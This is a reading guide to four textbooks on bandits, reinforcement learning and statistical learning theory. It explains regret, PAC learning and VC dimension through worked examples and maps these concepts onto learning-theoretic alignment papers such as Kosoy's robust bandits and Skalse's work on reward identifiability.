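# Textbooks and courses in bandit and reinforcement-learning theory for readers of learning-theoretic alignment research

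## Bandits, reinforcement learning and the four standard texts

Learning theory is the branch of computer science and statistics that proves results about how much experience a learner needs to perform well. Part of it concerns prediction, where a program sees labelled examples and then labels new ones. Bandit theory and reinforcement-learning theory concern learners whose actions determine what they see next. Some researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them) state their results in this mathematics, as bounds on how badly a learning agent can do, and their papers are hard to follow without the background. Four texts, two published books and two free online manuscripts, cover most of it. None was written for alignment researchers, and they sometimes use the same term in different senses.

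### Bandits and regret

A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among actions, called arms, in which the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) traces the problem to William Thompson, who in 1933 worried about medical trials that keep allocating treatments blindly as evidence about the drug accumulates. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how people play a two-armed version of the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

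Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the difficulty with a player who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever has paid $20 in total and the right lever $10. The left lever looks better, but five pulls of each is very little evidence. The player loses money by testing the right lever again if it really is worse, or by ignoring it if it was just unlucky.

*Regret* is the reward a learner loses, summed over all rounds, compared with a stated benchmark, usually the policy of always pulling the best arm. (A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.) If arm *a* pays μₐ on average and the game lasts *n* rounds, the regret is

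Rₙ = n · maxₐ μₐ − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ],

where Xₜ is the reward in round *t* and E stands for the average over all the chance involved.

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, always pulling the better arm earns 600 on average. A learner that pulls the worse arm 200 times earns 800 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.5 = 580 on average, so its regret is 600 − 580 = 20. Equivalently, each of the 200 pulls of the worse arm loses 0.1 on average. The learner can't calculate its regret because it doesn't know the true means. The total reward from one run wouldn't reveal the regret either, because chance alone typically moves that total by about 16 in either direction.

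Whether a regret of 20 after 1,000 rounds is good depends on how regret grows as the game goes on. A learner that keeps pulling the worse arm in a fifth of all rounds has a regret of 2,000 after 100,000 rounds and is still losing 0.02 per round. Even if it has worked out which arm is better, it pulls that arm no more often than before. If regret instead grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches only 200 at round 100,000, and the average loss per round falls to 0.002. Regret in this example is 0.1 times the number of bad pulls, so if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the share of bad pulls shrinks towards zero. Lattimore and Szepesvári therefore expect a good learner to have *sublinear* regret, meaning that Rₙ/n goes to 0 as *n* grows.

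The requirement is only meaningful if it applies to every environment the learner might face. "Always pull the left arm" has zero regret whenever the left arm happens to be best, even though it learns nothing. Theorists therefore study worst cases. A *minimax bound* is a guarantee, or a limit, that holds for the hardest problem in a class. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, write the underlying quantity as a minimum over algorithms of a maximum over models, which is the smallest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve. Proving an upper bound on it requires showing that one algorithm does well on every problem in the class, while proving a lower bound requires an argument that covers every possible algorithm.

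For arms with rewards of 0 or 1, theorists have matching lower and upper bounds on worst-case regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a lower bound of Ω(√n) for any policy over n rounds, and some policies achieve O(√n). Ω means "at least" and O means "at most", both up to a constant factor. The notation hides these constants, which matter in practice. For example, √1,000 is about 32, but without the constants we can't judge whether a regret of 20 after 1,000 rounds is impressive.

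### States, hypothesis classes and realizability

In a bandit problem, the agent's choice doesn't affect its later options. Reinforcement learning drops that restriction. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action yields a reward and moves the environment to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) add a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent waits for it. In their navigation example, the agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching its goal and nothing before, so a route of *d* steps is worth γ to the power *d*. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step route is worth about 0.90 and a twenty-step route about 0.82, so the best policy is to take the shortest path.

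Foster and Rakhlin set up reinforcement learning differently, as *episodic learning*, where the environment returns to a starting state after a fixed number of steps and the learner tries again. In either setting, regret is measured against the best policy for the MDP instead of the best arm. The meaning of "horizon" also varies between texts. Lattimore and Szepesvári use it for the total number of rounds, while Agarwal and colleagues use it for how far ahead the discount factor makes the agent look.

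A *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate models or predictors the learner searches. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces it with the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. Before tasting any, the learner might decide to consider only rules that draw a rectangle in the colour–softness plane and call everything inside it tasty. When the learner acts, the candidates are usually whole environments, and Lattimore and Szepesvári call the set an "environment class", while Foster and Rakhlin call it a "model class". Without some restriction on the candidates, the learner cannot generalize from the cases it has seen. A larger class assumes less about the world but generally takes more data to search.

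*Realizability* is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains a correct description of the environment. Its strength varies between the books. In their opening chapters, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David require the class to contain a rule that makes no errors, so inputs with identical features must have identical labels. Foster and Rakhlin require only that the class contain the true average outcome for each input (or the true probabilities, when the task is to predict probabilities), which allows for noise. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that their version holds in most practical problems and soon drop it in favour of agnostic learning, where the learner has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, even if that rule is poor.

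### The learning-theoretic agenda

The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's programme for founding AI alignment on mathematical theories of learning agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that experiments alone cannot give much confidence about how a system will behave at new scales or in new domains. With a theory, researchers could prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions, roughly as cryptographers prove a protocol secure, and then concentrate on whether the assumptions hold. In her account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so learning which hypothesis is true means converging on the best behaviour for that hypothesis, whichever it is. Regret bounds are the most common way to state this in reinforcement learning, and they also show how fast the agent converges. Speed matters for alignment because an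 AI meant to learn what people value must do so from a realistic amount of information. Kosoy does not think it enough for an agent to do well on average across many possible worlds, since we observe only one.

Kosoy's papers nonetheless differ from the textbooks, mostly in their assumptions. One problem is irreversible mistakes, which she calls traps. Suppose that in one environment action A leads permanently to a state with reward 1 every round and action B to a state with reward 0, and that in another environment the two actions are swapped. The learner can't tell which environment it is in before its first move, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the available reward on average, however long the game lasts. No algorithm therefore has sublinear regret on a class that contains both environments. Standard theorems avoid this by resetting the environment or by assuming that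 the agent can always return to earlier states. The other disagreement is over realizability. An agent with limited computing power can only consider hypotheses simple enough for it to handle, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats it as unreasonable to assume that the real world is among them, especially when the world contains other agents that are modelling the first one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel in response, represents uncertainty by sets of probability distributions instead of single ones.

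### The four texts

| Text | Date and status | Price | Length | Stated prerequisites | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning* | 2014, published book | Free PDF for personal use; $75 in hardback | 397 pages | Basic probability, linear algebra, analysis and algorithms | What is learning, when is it possible, and how much data and computing time does it take? |
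| Lattimore and Szepesvári, *Bandit Algorithms* | 2020, published book | Free PDF; $59 in hardback | 536 pages | Basic analysis and calculus, some linear algebra | How should a learner divide its time between trying uncertain options and using the best one so far? |
| Agarwal and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* | January 2022, working draft | Free | About 200 pages | None stated | How much data and computation does it take to find a good policy in an MDP? |
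| Foster and Rakhlin, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* | 2023, revised September 2026, online monograph | Free | About 205 pages | No list; an opening section reviews the background | What makes a decision problem easy or hard, and how can an algorithm learn from as few interactions as possible? |

The questions for three of the texts are close to the authors' wording. Alekh Agarwal, Nan Jiang, Sham Kakade and Wen Sun wrote no preface, so I inferred their question from what they prove.

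The free copies are good enough to study from, so cost is no obstacle. The free copy of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David has the same section numbers as the printed book but different page numbers, so it is safer to look things up by section. Section numbers in Foster and Rakhlin may have moved in the September 2026 text, so readers should check older citations against it.

The stated prerequisites are a minimum. Lattimore and Szepesvári ask for little, and they say that most of their chapters should take an afternoon to read. But they use the notation of measure-theoretic probability, the formal version of the subject that mathematicians use, and a reader who has never seen it will need to read their introductory chapter on it first. Agarwal and colleagues state no prerequisites, but their draft is not easy. Within a few pages of defining an MDP, they prove that a matrix has an inverse. They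 also ask readers on the title page to report errors, and the first lemma contains one, an average over the agent's next action in an equation where that action is already fixed. A reader who knows the correct equation won't be misled, but a beginner could lose an hour to it.

The four texts complement each other fairly well. Foster and Rakhlin refer readers to Agarwal and colleagues for the theory of common reinforcement-learning methods and to Lattimore and Szepesvári for bandits. They mostly leave infinite hypothesis classes aside and list Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David among the standard references on that topic.

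### Three reading goals

How much of these texts readers need depends on why they are reading a technical paper. A typical theorem is that, for every environment in some class, the algorithm's regret after *n* rounds is at most a constant times √n.

*Following* the paper's results means understanding what that sentence claims, including what benchmark the regret is measured against, which environments the class leaves out, and whether √n is good for this kind of problem. This requires the definitions and some familiarity with typical bounds, but most proofs can wait.

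*Checking* its proofs takes much more work. In the two-armed example, a proof would have to show that the average payout from a couple of hundred pulls is unlikely to be far from the arm's true mean, then use that to bound the number of bad pulls. Arguments like this are hard to absorb by reading alone, so the number of exercises matters. Lattimore and Szepesvári provide more than 350, many with solutions, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David provide 123.

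*Extending* the paper means changing an assumption, for example by letting the payout probabilities drift over time, and finding out which results still hold. A researcher needs lower bounds as well as upper bounds to do this. When the old proof fails, the new theorem may be false or may just need a better proof, and only a lower bound can show that it is false.

Advice such as "read the chapter on upper confidence bounds" is of little use until the reader knows whether the goal is to follow a paper or to check one. Someone who wants to follow a paper can often stop at the statement of the main theorem, while someone who wants to check one has to work through the proof by hand.

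## Which alignment papers you want to read, and what they assume

Choosing papers before opening a textbook can save a reader months of studying material those papers never use. The papers below fall into three groups by the mathematics they need: bandits, online learning (predicting items one at a time, with no assumption about where the items come from) and Markov decision processes. Most come from Kosoy's agenda and rely on a few definitions that the four texts don't teach.

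### Credal sets, robust models and the maximin value

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used in place of a single distribution to express uncertainty. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed means that the set contains its boundary. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that adding the missing mixtures and boundary points to an arbitrary set leaves the worst-case average reward unchanged, so neither condition is restrictive here. If each round's reward is either 0 or 1, a distribution is determined by the probability of a 1, so a credal set is an interval of probabilities.

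A *robust model* assigns each action a credal set. Once the learner has acted, the environment picks any distribution from that set and draws the outcome from it. It may pick a different one next round, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write h(x) for the credal set that the model h assigns to arm x, and define

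v(x) = min { E[r(x, y)] : y drawn from P, P in h(x) } and V = maxₓ v(x),

where y is the outcome and r(x, y) the reward. So v(x) is the average reward that arm x guarantees if the environment does its worst, and V, the *maximin value*, is the best guarantee available.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Ahamed, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process resets both probabilities every round. The guaranteed expected payoffs are 0.3 and 0.4, so the maximin choice is arm 2, with a value of 0.4. A Bayesian agent can't act on the intervals alone because it needs a prior over the probabilities. It pulls arm 1 if it is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, but arm 2 if it spreads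 its belief evenly over the intervals.

With a robust model, regret compares the learner's total reward over T rounds with T · V. Suppose the mean reward is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 in each of 1,000 rounds. A learner that always pulls arm 2 earns 400 on average. Its regret is 0 by this benchmark but 300 by the usual definition, because always pulling arm 1 would have earned 700. Readers who skim the definition of regret in these papers are likely to misjudge the main theorem.

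With the weaker benchmark, the learner needs only a weaker form of realizability. Its hypothesis class has to contain a robust model whose constraints the world satisfies, and that model can leave everything else unspecified. Kosoy and Pathak explain the need for this with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. The strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob faces an opponent his class doesn't contain. Agnostic learning, the textbook answer to this problem, usually needs an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning.

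Robust bandits with only a few arms need no new theory. Adversarial bandit algorithms such as Exp3 make no assumption about how rewards arise, and they collect nearly as much reward as the best fixed arm in hindsight. That arm does at least as well as the arm with the best guaranteed average reward, so low regret in the adversarial sense implies low regret in the robust sense. But Exp3's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of arms, so it gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many.

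### Papers that need bandit theory

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* is about that infinite case. Her running example is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. Traffic on one road averages an unknown constant. The total number of trips from a residential district to the beach and the cinema averages another unknown constant, but the split between them depends unpredictably on the weather, the films showing and the lights. The credal set contains every distribution with those two averages. Ordinary stochastic bandit theory doesn't apply, because the traffic doesn't come from a fixed distribution. Adversarial theory for infinitely many arms requires the reward to vary regularly with the arm, but here drivers may abruptly change their habits when the duration of a red light crosses some threshold.

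Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that are still compatible with the data. It picks the one with the highest maximin value and plays that hypothesis's best arm over and over until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the set. Then it shrinks the set and chooses again. This is optimism, the standard bandit principle, applied to guarantees instead of averages. Over N rounds the regret is at most about

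R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N,

ignoring logarithms and a term that barely grows with N. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and D_W the number of linear conditions each hypothesis puts on the average outcome. R measures how large the hypotheses are in a suitable norm. S measures how sharply the linear conditions cut through the space of possible outcomes, and it approaches 0 when they only graze its edge.

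Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that a √N bound of this kind has to depend on R and S. Her upper bound isn't tight. For ordinary linear bandits, where the average reward is a linear function of the arm's D features, it gives D²√N, while a 2008 algorithm by Dani, Hayes and Kakade achieves D√N up to logarithms. The theorem also covers only hypotheses that fix certain averages exactly. If the hypotheses only set limits on an average, as the intervals in the two-arm example do, the worst-case regret can grow almost linearly. In one family she constructs, it grows at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 when D is 21.

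Readers need to know about regret, optimism, linear bandits and a little about adversarial bandits. The thesis opens with a dozen pages summarising these topics, zero-sum games and credal sets, so readers who only want to follow the results can start there once they have met upper confidence bounds. The summary states the standard theorems without proving them. Checking the main proof takes considerably more background, namely concentration inequalities (bounds on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean) and some convex geometry. A revised version of the thesis has since appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and Kosoy now calls the setting "robust bandits".

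Kosoy left open how long IUCB takes to run. Kosoy and Pathak study this question in a special case where the arms and the outcomes each form a solid ball, the reward is linear and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations. They first describe a slow version of their learner. Following it is a good test of whether a reader knows enough bandit theory. The learner plays one arm for each block of n rounds and keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. For each arm it finds the worst outcome inside the ellipsoid, and it plays the arm whose worst outcome is best. If a block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

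Only about log n blocks can trigger an enlargement, and each adds at most about n to the regret. The other blocks, at most T/n of them, add about √n each. The total is roughly n log n + T/√n, and choosing n = T^(2/3) makes both terms about T^(2/3). The final version ends a block as soon as its data look wrong, which reduces the regret to about √T. No learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits as a special case.

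The computation takes polynomial time only for certain shapes of the outcome and arm sets. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, which is the natural case when a round has finitely many possible results, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The same happens if the arms form a polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

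The main text sketches each proof and should be readable to anyone who has worked through linear bandits. The full proofs are in appendices, and checking them requires convex duality as well as the bandit material. AI models drafted the appendices from the authors' notes, and the authors then revised them. GPT-6 Astra also found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T.

Ahamed and colleagues' paper needs the least theory of the group because they built a working agent and ran it. Their main experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an order the agent doesn't know. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000 instead. The Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to its world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for the order of the arms but assigns none to whether the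 world is safe or risky, and chooses the action with the better worst case.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent outperforms the Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian agent's prior is badly wrong. When the prior is right, the two do equally well in risky worlds, but the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times higher in mostly safe ones. The regrets in the table are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 rounds. If those are the settings, a pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent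 that knew which arm gave rewards more often would then avoid the trapped arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. The experiment tested a prior of 1%, and a moderately cautious prior would probably have done much better.

A second test uses Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing $1, untouched. The agent correctly takes only the opaque box when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

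The paper measures regret against the usual benchmark, the best policy for the true environment, and reports regret bounds that remain linear. The two-arm example shows why, since always pulling arm 2 can lose 0.3 per round against the best arm, and always pulling arm 1 can lose up to 0.5. To follow the paper, a reader needs to know Bayesian updating and Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one model at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

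The paper also defines the *a-measure*, the object that infra-Bayesian agents update. An a-measure consists of a probability distribution multiplied by a scale λ, plus a constant b, and it assigns a reward function f the value λ · E[f] + b. The constant stores the value of possibilities an observation has ruled out, so that the agent doesn't abandon an earlier plan just because it has learned which branch it is on. These objects go beyond credal sets, and none of the four texts covers them.

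### Papers that need online learning

In online classification, a learner sees an item, predicts its label and then sees the true label. The standard measure of difficulty is the *Littlestone dimension* of the hypothesis class, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some hypothesis in the class is correct. The mistakes eventually stop if this dimension is finite, but the learner can be wrong every time if it is infinite.

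In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) changes the problem by letting each hypothesis allow several labels. One of her examples is predicting the motion of a car whose physics can be learned but whose driver can't be predicted. The learner predicts a set of labels, and it makes a mistake if the set excludes the true label (overconfidence) or includes a label that the true hypothesis forbids (underconfidence). With finitely many labels, she proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N, or equals N.

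The middle pattern has no counterpart in the classical theory. A small example shows how it arises. The items are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the labels are 0 and 1. Hypothesis k allows only the label 1 for the number k and allows both labels for every other number. The adversary starts with the number 0. If the learner predicts {1}, the adversary reveals the label 0, which makes the prediction an overconfidence mistake, and moves on to the next number. If the learner predicts {0, 1}, the adversary reveals the label 1 and presents the same number again. If the learner predicts {0, 1} n times in a row, the adversary can choose that number's hypothesis as the true one, which makes all n predictions too vague. Otherwise the learner predicts {1} within n rounds on each number and makes a mistake each time. Either way, the adversary can force n mistakes in about n² rounds.

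Kosoy assumes that some hypothesis in the class is correct, and she reports that classical methods for dropping this assumption don't seem to work in her setting. Her proofs count the branches of trees that represent the adversary's strategies, and they involve almost no probability and no bandits. This is the easiest technical paper in the agenda for a reader who knows only Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. It appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026.

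Outside Kosoy's agenda, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) requires much the same background. The paper deals with traps by letting the agent question a mentor a limited number of times. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. If the payoff is 0.99 in each of 100 rounds, the sum is 99 out of a possible 100, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is only 37%.

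"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online model, and the agent can apply what it learns to similar inputs, then both its regret and its rate of questions can fall towards zero. Learnability here depends on the Littlestone dimension or, if the inputs are not too adversarial, the *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The paper cites Littlestone's 1988 paper and Kosoy's earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning, which also lets an agent ask for help to avoid traps.

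### Papers that need Markov decision processes

Kosoy's 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues for building alignment on learning theory and lists research directions, so it has no single theorem to work towards. Readers who understand regret, MDPs and realizability can follow the argument. It is most useful before the technical papers because it explains why Kosoy wants these particular bounds. Its later parts draw on computability and algorithmic information theory, which bandit theory won't help with.

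Joar Skalse's work on reward learning needs MDPs and almost no bandit theory. He studies how much an observer can infer about an agent's reward function from its behaviour, which matters for any plan to teach an AI what people want by letting it watch them. The central difficulty is that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory the added terms are

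(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). That depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so every policy keeps its rank, and nobody can tell the two reward functions apart by watching an agent that acts optimally. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and co-authors, 2023) works out which changes to the reward can't be detected from each of several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. Skalse has also studied what goes wrong when the observer has a mistaken model of how the agent's behaviour relates to its reward.

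Readers need to know about policies, discounting and value functions (the expected future reward from each state). Regret barely appears, so Agarwal and colleagues' opening material on MDPs is better preparation than anything in Lattimore and Szepesvári.

### Which of the four texts these papers cite

The papers' bibliographies are a poor guide to what you need to know before reading them. Of the four texts, Kosoy's thesis cites only Lattimore and Szepesvári, for four theorems in chapters 7, 9 and 27. *Ambiguous Online Learning* cites only Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Kosoy and Pathak cite none of the four, even though their learner would be hard to understand without linear bandit theory. Ahamed and colleagues instead cite Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the usual first textbook on reinforcement learning, which teaches algorithms and contains little on regret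 bounds.

None of these papers cites Agarwal and colleagues or Foster and Rakhlin. The table below also omits Foster and Rakhlin, because readers first need their decision-estimation coefficient for Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which extends robust bandits to a broader class of problems. For each paper, the table lists the concepts a reader needs, which of the four texts to learn them from first, and whether they are needed to follow the results or to check the proofs.

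| Paper | Notion the reader needs | Text that first teaches it | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | Regret, optimism, linear and adversarial bandits | Lattimore and Szepesvári | Following |
| | Concentration inequalities | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Checking |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Optimism, linear bandits | Lattimore and Szepesvári | Following |
| | NP-hardness of learning problems | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Following |
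| Ahamed and colleagues | Bayesian bandits, Thompson sampling | Lattimore and Szepesvári | Following |
| | Infra-Bayesian updating | None | Following |
| Kosoy, *Ambiguous Online Learning* | Mistake bounds, Littlestone dimension | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Following |
| | Weighted-majority algorithms | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Checking |
| *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* | Littlestone and VC dimensions | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Following |
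| Kosoy, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* | Regret | Lattimore and Szepesvári | Following |
| | MDPs | Agarwal and colleagues | Following |
| Skalse's papers on reward learning | MDPs, discounting, value functions | Agarwal and colleagues | Following |

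## Learning from data: Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David

Most regret proofs include a step showing that, after enough data, the learner is unlikely to be badly wrong about which hypothesis is true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David teach this step in its simplest form, where the learner predicts but never acts. Of the book's 31 chapters, alignment readers need Part I (chapters 2 to 8) and chapter 21 on online learning, about 100 pages in total.

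Kosoy recommends the same selection in her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she uses with the researchers she mentors. She warns that many entries might not be the best sources on their topics and she hasn't read all of them in full. She has also recorded lectures on statistical learning theory.

One example is enough to compare the book's main results. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules for predicting whether a papaya is tasty. The goal is to find, with at least 95% probability, a rule that is wrong on at most 10% of new papayas. In the book's notation, the allowed error is ε = 0.1 and the allowed probability of failure is δ = 0.05.

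### When one hypothesis is perfect

Suppose first that one of the 1,000 rules is never wrong. The learner tastes m papayas drawn at random and picks any rule that got all of them right. This can fail only if a bad rule, one that errs on more than 10% of papayas, happens to fit the whole sample.

A bad rule gets one random papaya right with probability below 0.9, and m papayas in a row with probability below 0.9^m, which is at most e^(−0.1m). There are fewer than 1,000 bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits the sample is below 1,000 · e^(−0.1m). Adding up the chances of separate failures in this way is called the *union bound*. The total falls to 0.05 when

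m = ln(1,000/0.05) / 0.1 = ln(20,000) / 0.1 ≈ 99.03,

so 100 papayas suffice. The number of rules enters only through its logarithm, so a million rules would need 169 papayas.

The general definition has the same form. A hypothesis class is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable if some algorithm, given m(ε, δ) random examples, has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution of inputs and every labelling that some hypothesis in the class gets right. The number m(ε, δ) can't depend on the distribution or the labelling, so the guarantee covers the hardest case, as a minimax bound does. Chapter 7 considers a weaker definition that lets the number depend on the distribution. Under that definition, an algorithm that memorizes its examples and never generalizes counts as successful if there are only countably many possible inputs.

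### When no hypothesis is perfect

When no rule is perfect, the learner can't discard a rule after one mistake, because even the best rule makes mistakes. Instead, it picks the rule with the fewest errors on the sample, which the book calls *empirical risk minimization*.

The method works if the sample gives an accurate error rate for all 1,000 rules at once, a property called *uniform convergence*. Suppose every rule's error rate on the sample is within 0.05 of its true error rate. The chosen rule did at least as well on the sample as the best rule. Its true error is at most 0.05 above its sample error, and the best rule's is at most 0.05 below, so the chosen rule's true error is at most 0.1 higher than the best rule's.

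To find out how many papayas this takes, the book uses *Hoeffding's inequality*. If you average m independent values between 0 and 1, the chance of missing the true mean by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). With t = 0.05 that is 2e^(−0.005m) for each rule, and the union bound gives 2,000 · e^(−0.005m) for all of them. This falls to 0.05 when

m = ln(40,000) / 0.005 ≈ 2,119.3,

so 2,120 papayas suffice.

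Dropping the assumption of a perfect rule therefore multiplies the data needed by 21, and the guarantee is also weaker. If the best rule is wrong on 30% of papayas, the learner may end up with one that is wrong on 40%. The gap in data widens as ε shrinks, because the first formula contains 1/ε and the second 1/ε². At ε = 0.01 the formulas give 991 and about 212,000 examples. The square can't be avoided in general, since chapter 28 proves a lower bound of the same order.

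Learning can also take more computing time when no rule fits the data perfectly. Suppose each rule is a box in n dimensions that labels everything inside it as tasty. If some box fits the data perfectly, the learner can find one by taking the smallest and largest value of each feature among the tasty examples. If none does, finding the box with the fewest errors is NP-hard as n grows.

The upper confidence bounds used in bandit theory come from the same two steps, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. The derivation needs some extra care because the learner decides how many samples each arm gets.

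### Infinite classes and VC dimension

Counting hypotheses gives no useful bound on the sample size when there are infinitely many, as with the rules "tasty if the softness is below a" for every real number a. But this class is still easy to learn. If some threshold classifies every papaya correctly, a sample of 37 is enough for the same accuracy and confidence.

The reason is the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules can label a single papaya either way, but no threshold labels the softer of two papayas tasty and the firmer one not, so their VC dimension is 1. Any class of 1,000 rules has a VC dimension of at most 9, because labelling ten inputs in every possible way takes 1,024 rules.

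A large VC dimension makes learning hard. If a class can label some set of 2m inputs in every way, seeing the labels of m of them gives no information about the rest. Chapter 5 uses this idea to prove the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Chapter 6 applies the theorem to such a class to show that, for any algorithm, there is a problem that some hypothesis in the class solves perfectly but on which the algorithm, after m examples, has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

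A small VC dimension makes learning easy because a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in only about m^d ways once m is larger than d (*Sauer's lemma*). For example, thresholds produce only 101 of the 2^100 possible labellings of 100 papayas. The proof then replaces the number of rules in the union bound with the number of distinct labellings. To justify this, it compares the sample with an imaginary second sample, so that only finitely many inputs matter.

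For yes-or-no predictions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. If no hypothesis in the class is perfect, learning takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples.

### Online learning

All of these results assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. An agent's experience rarely fits this assumption, because what it sees depends on what it did earlier. Chapter 21 drops the assumption and lets an adversary choose each example the learner must label.

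Suppose again that one of the 1,000 rules is perfect. The *Halving* algorithm takes a majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the algorithm discards them. After M mistakes, at most 1,000/2^M rules are left, and the perfect rule is always one of them. So M is at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97, and Halving makes at most 9 mistakes, however many papayas it classifies. The bound involves no ε or δ. It doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so the ninth could come after a million papayas.

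Taking a vote can prevent many mistakes. Suppose rule j labels only papaya j tasty. A learner that follows a single uncontradicted rule, without voting, can make 999 mistakes, because the adversary can keep showing it the one papaya its current rule labels tasty and revealing that it isn't. Halving makes at most one mistake on this class. With random samples, following any uncontradicted rule would work.

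An exercise at the end of the chapter connects the two settings. If the papayas are random draws and the algorithm runs for T rounds, the predictor it was using in a randomly chosen round has an expected error of at most 9/T. So 90 papayas are enough to bring this down to 0.1. That is close to the earlier figure of 100, although the new bound holds on average instead of with 95% confidence.

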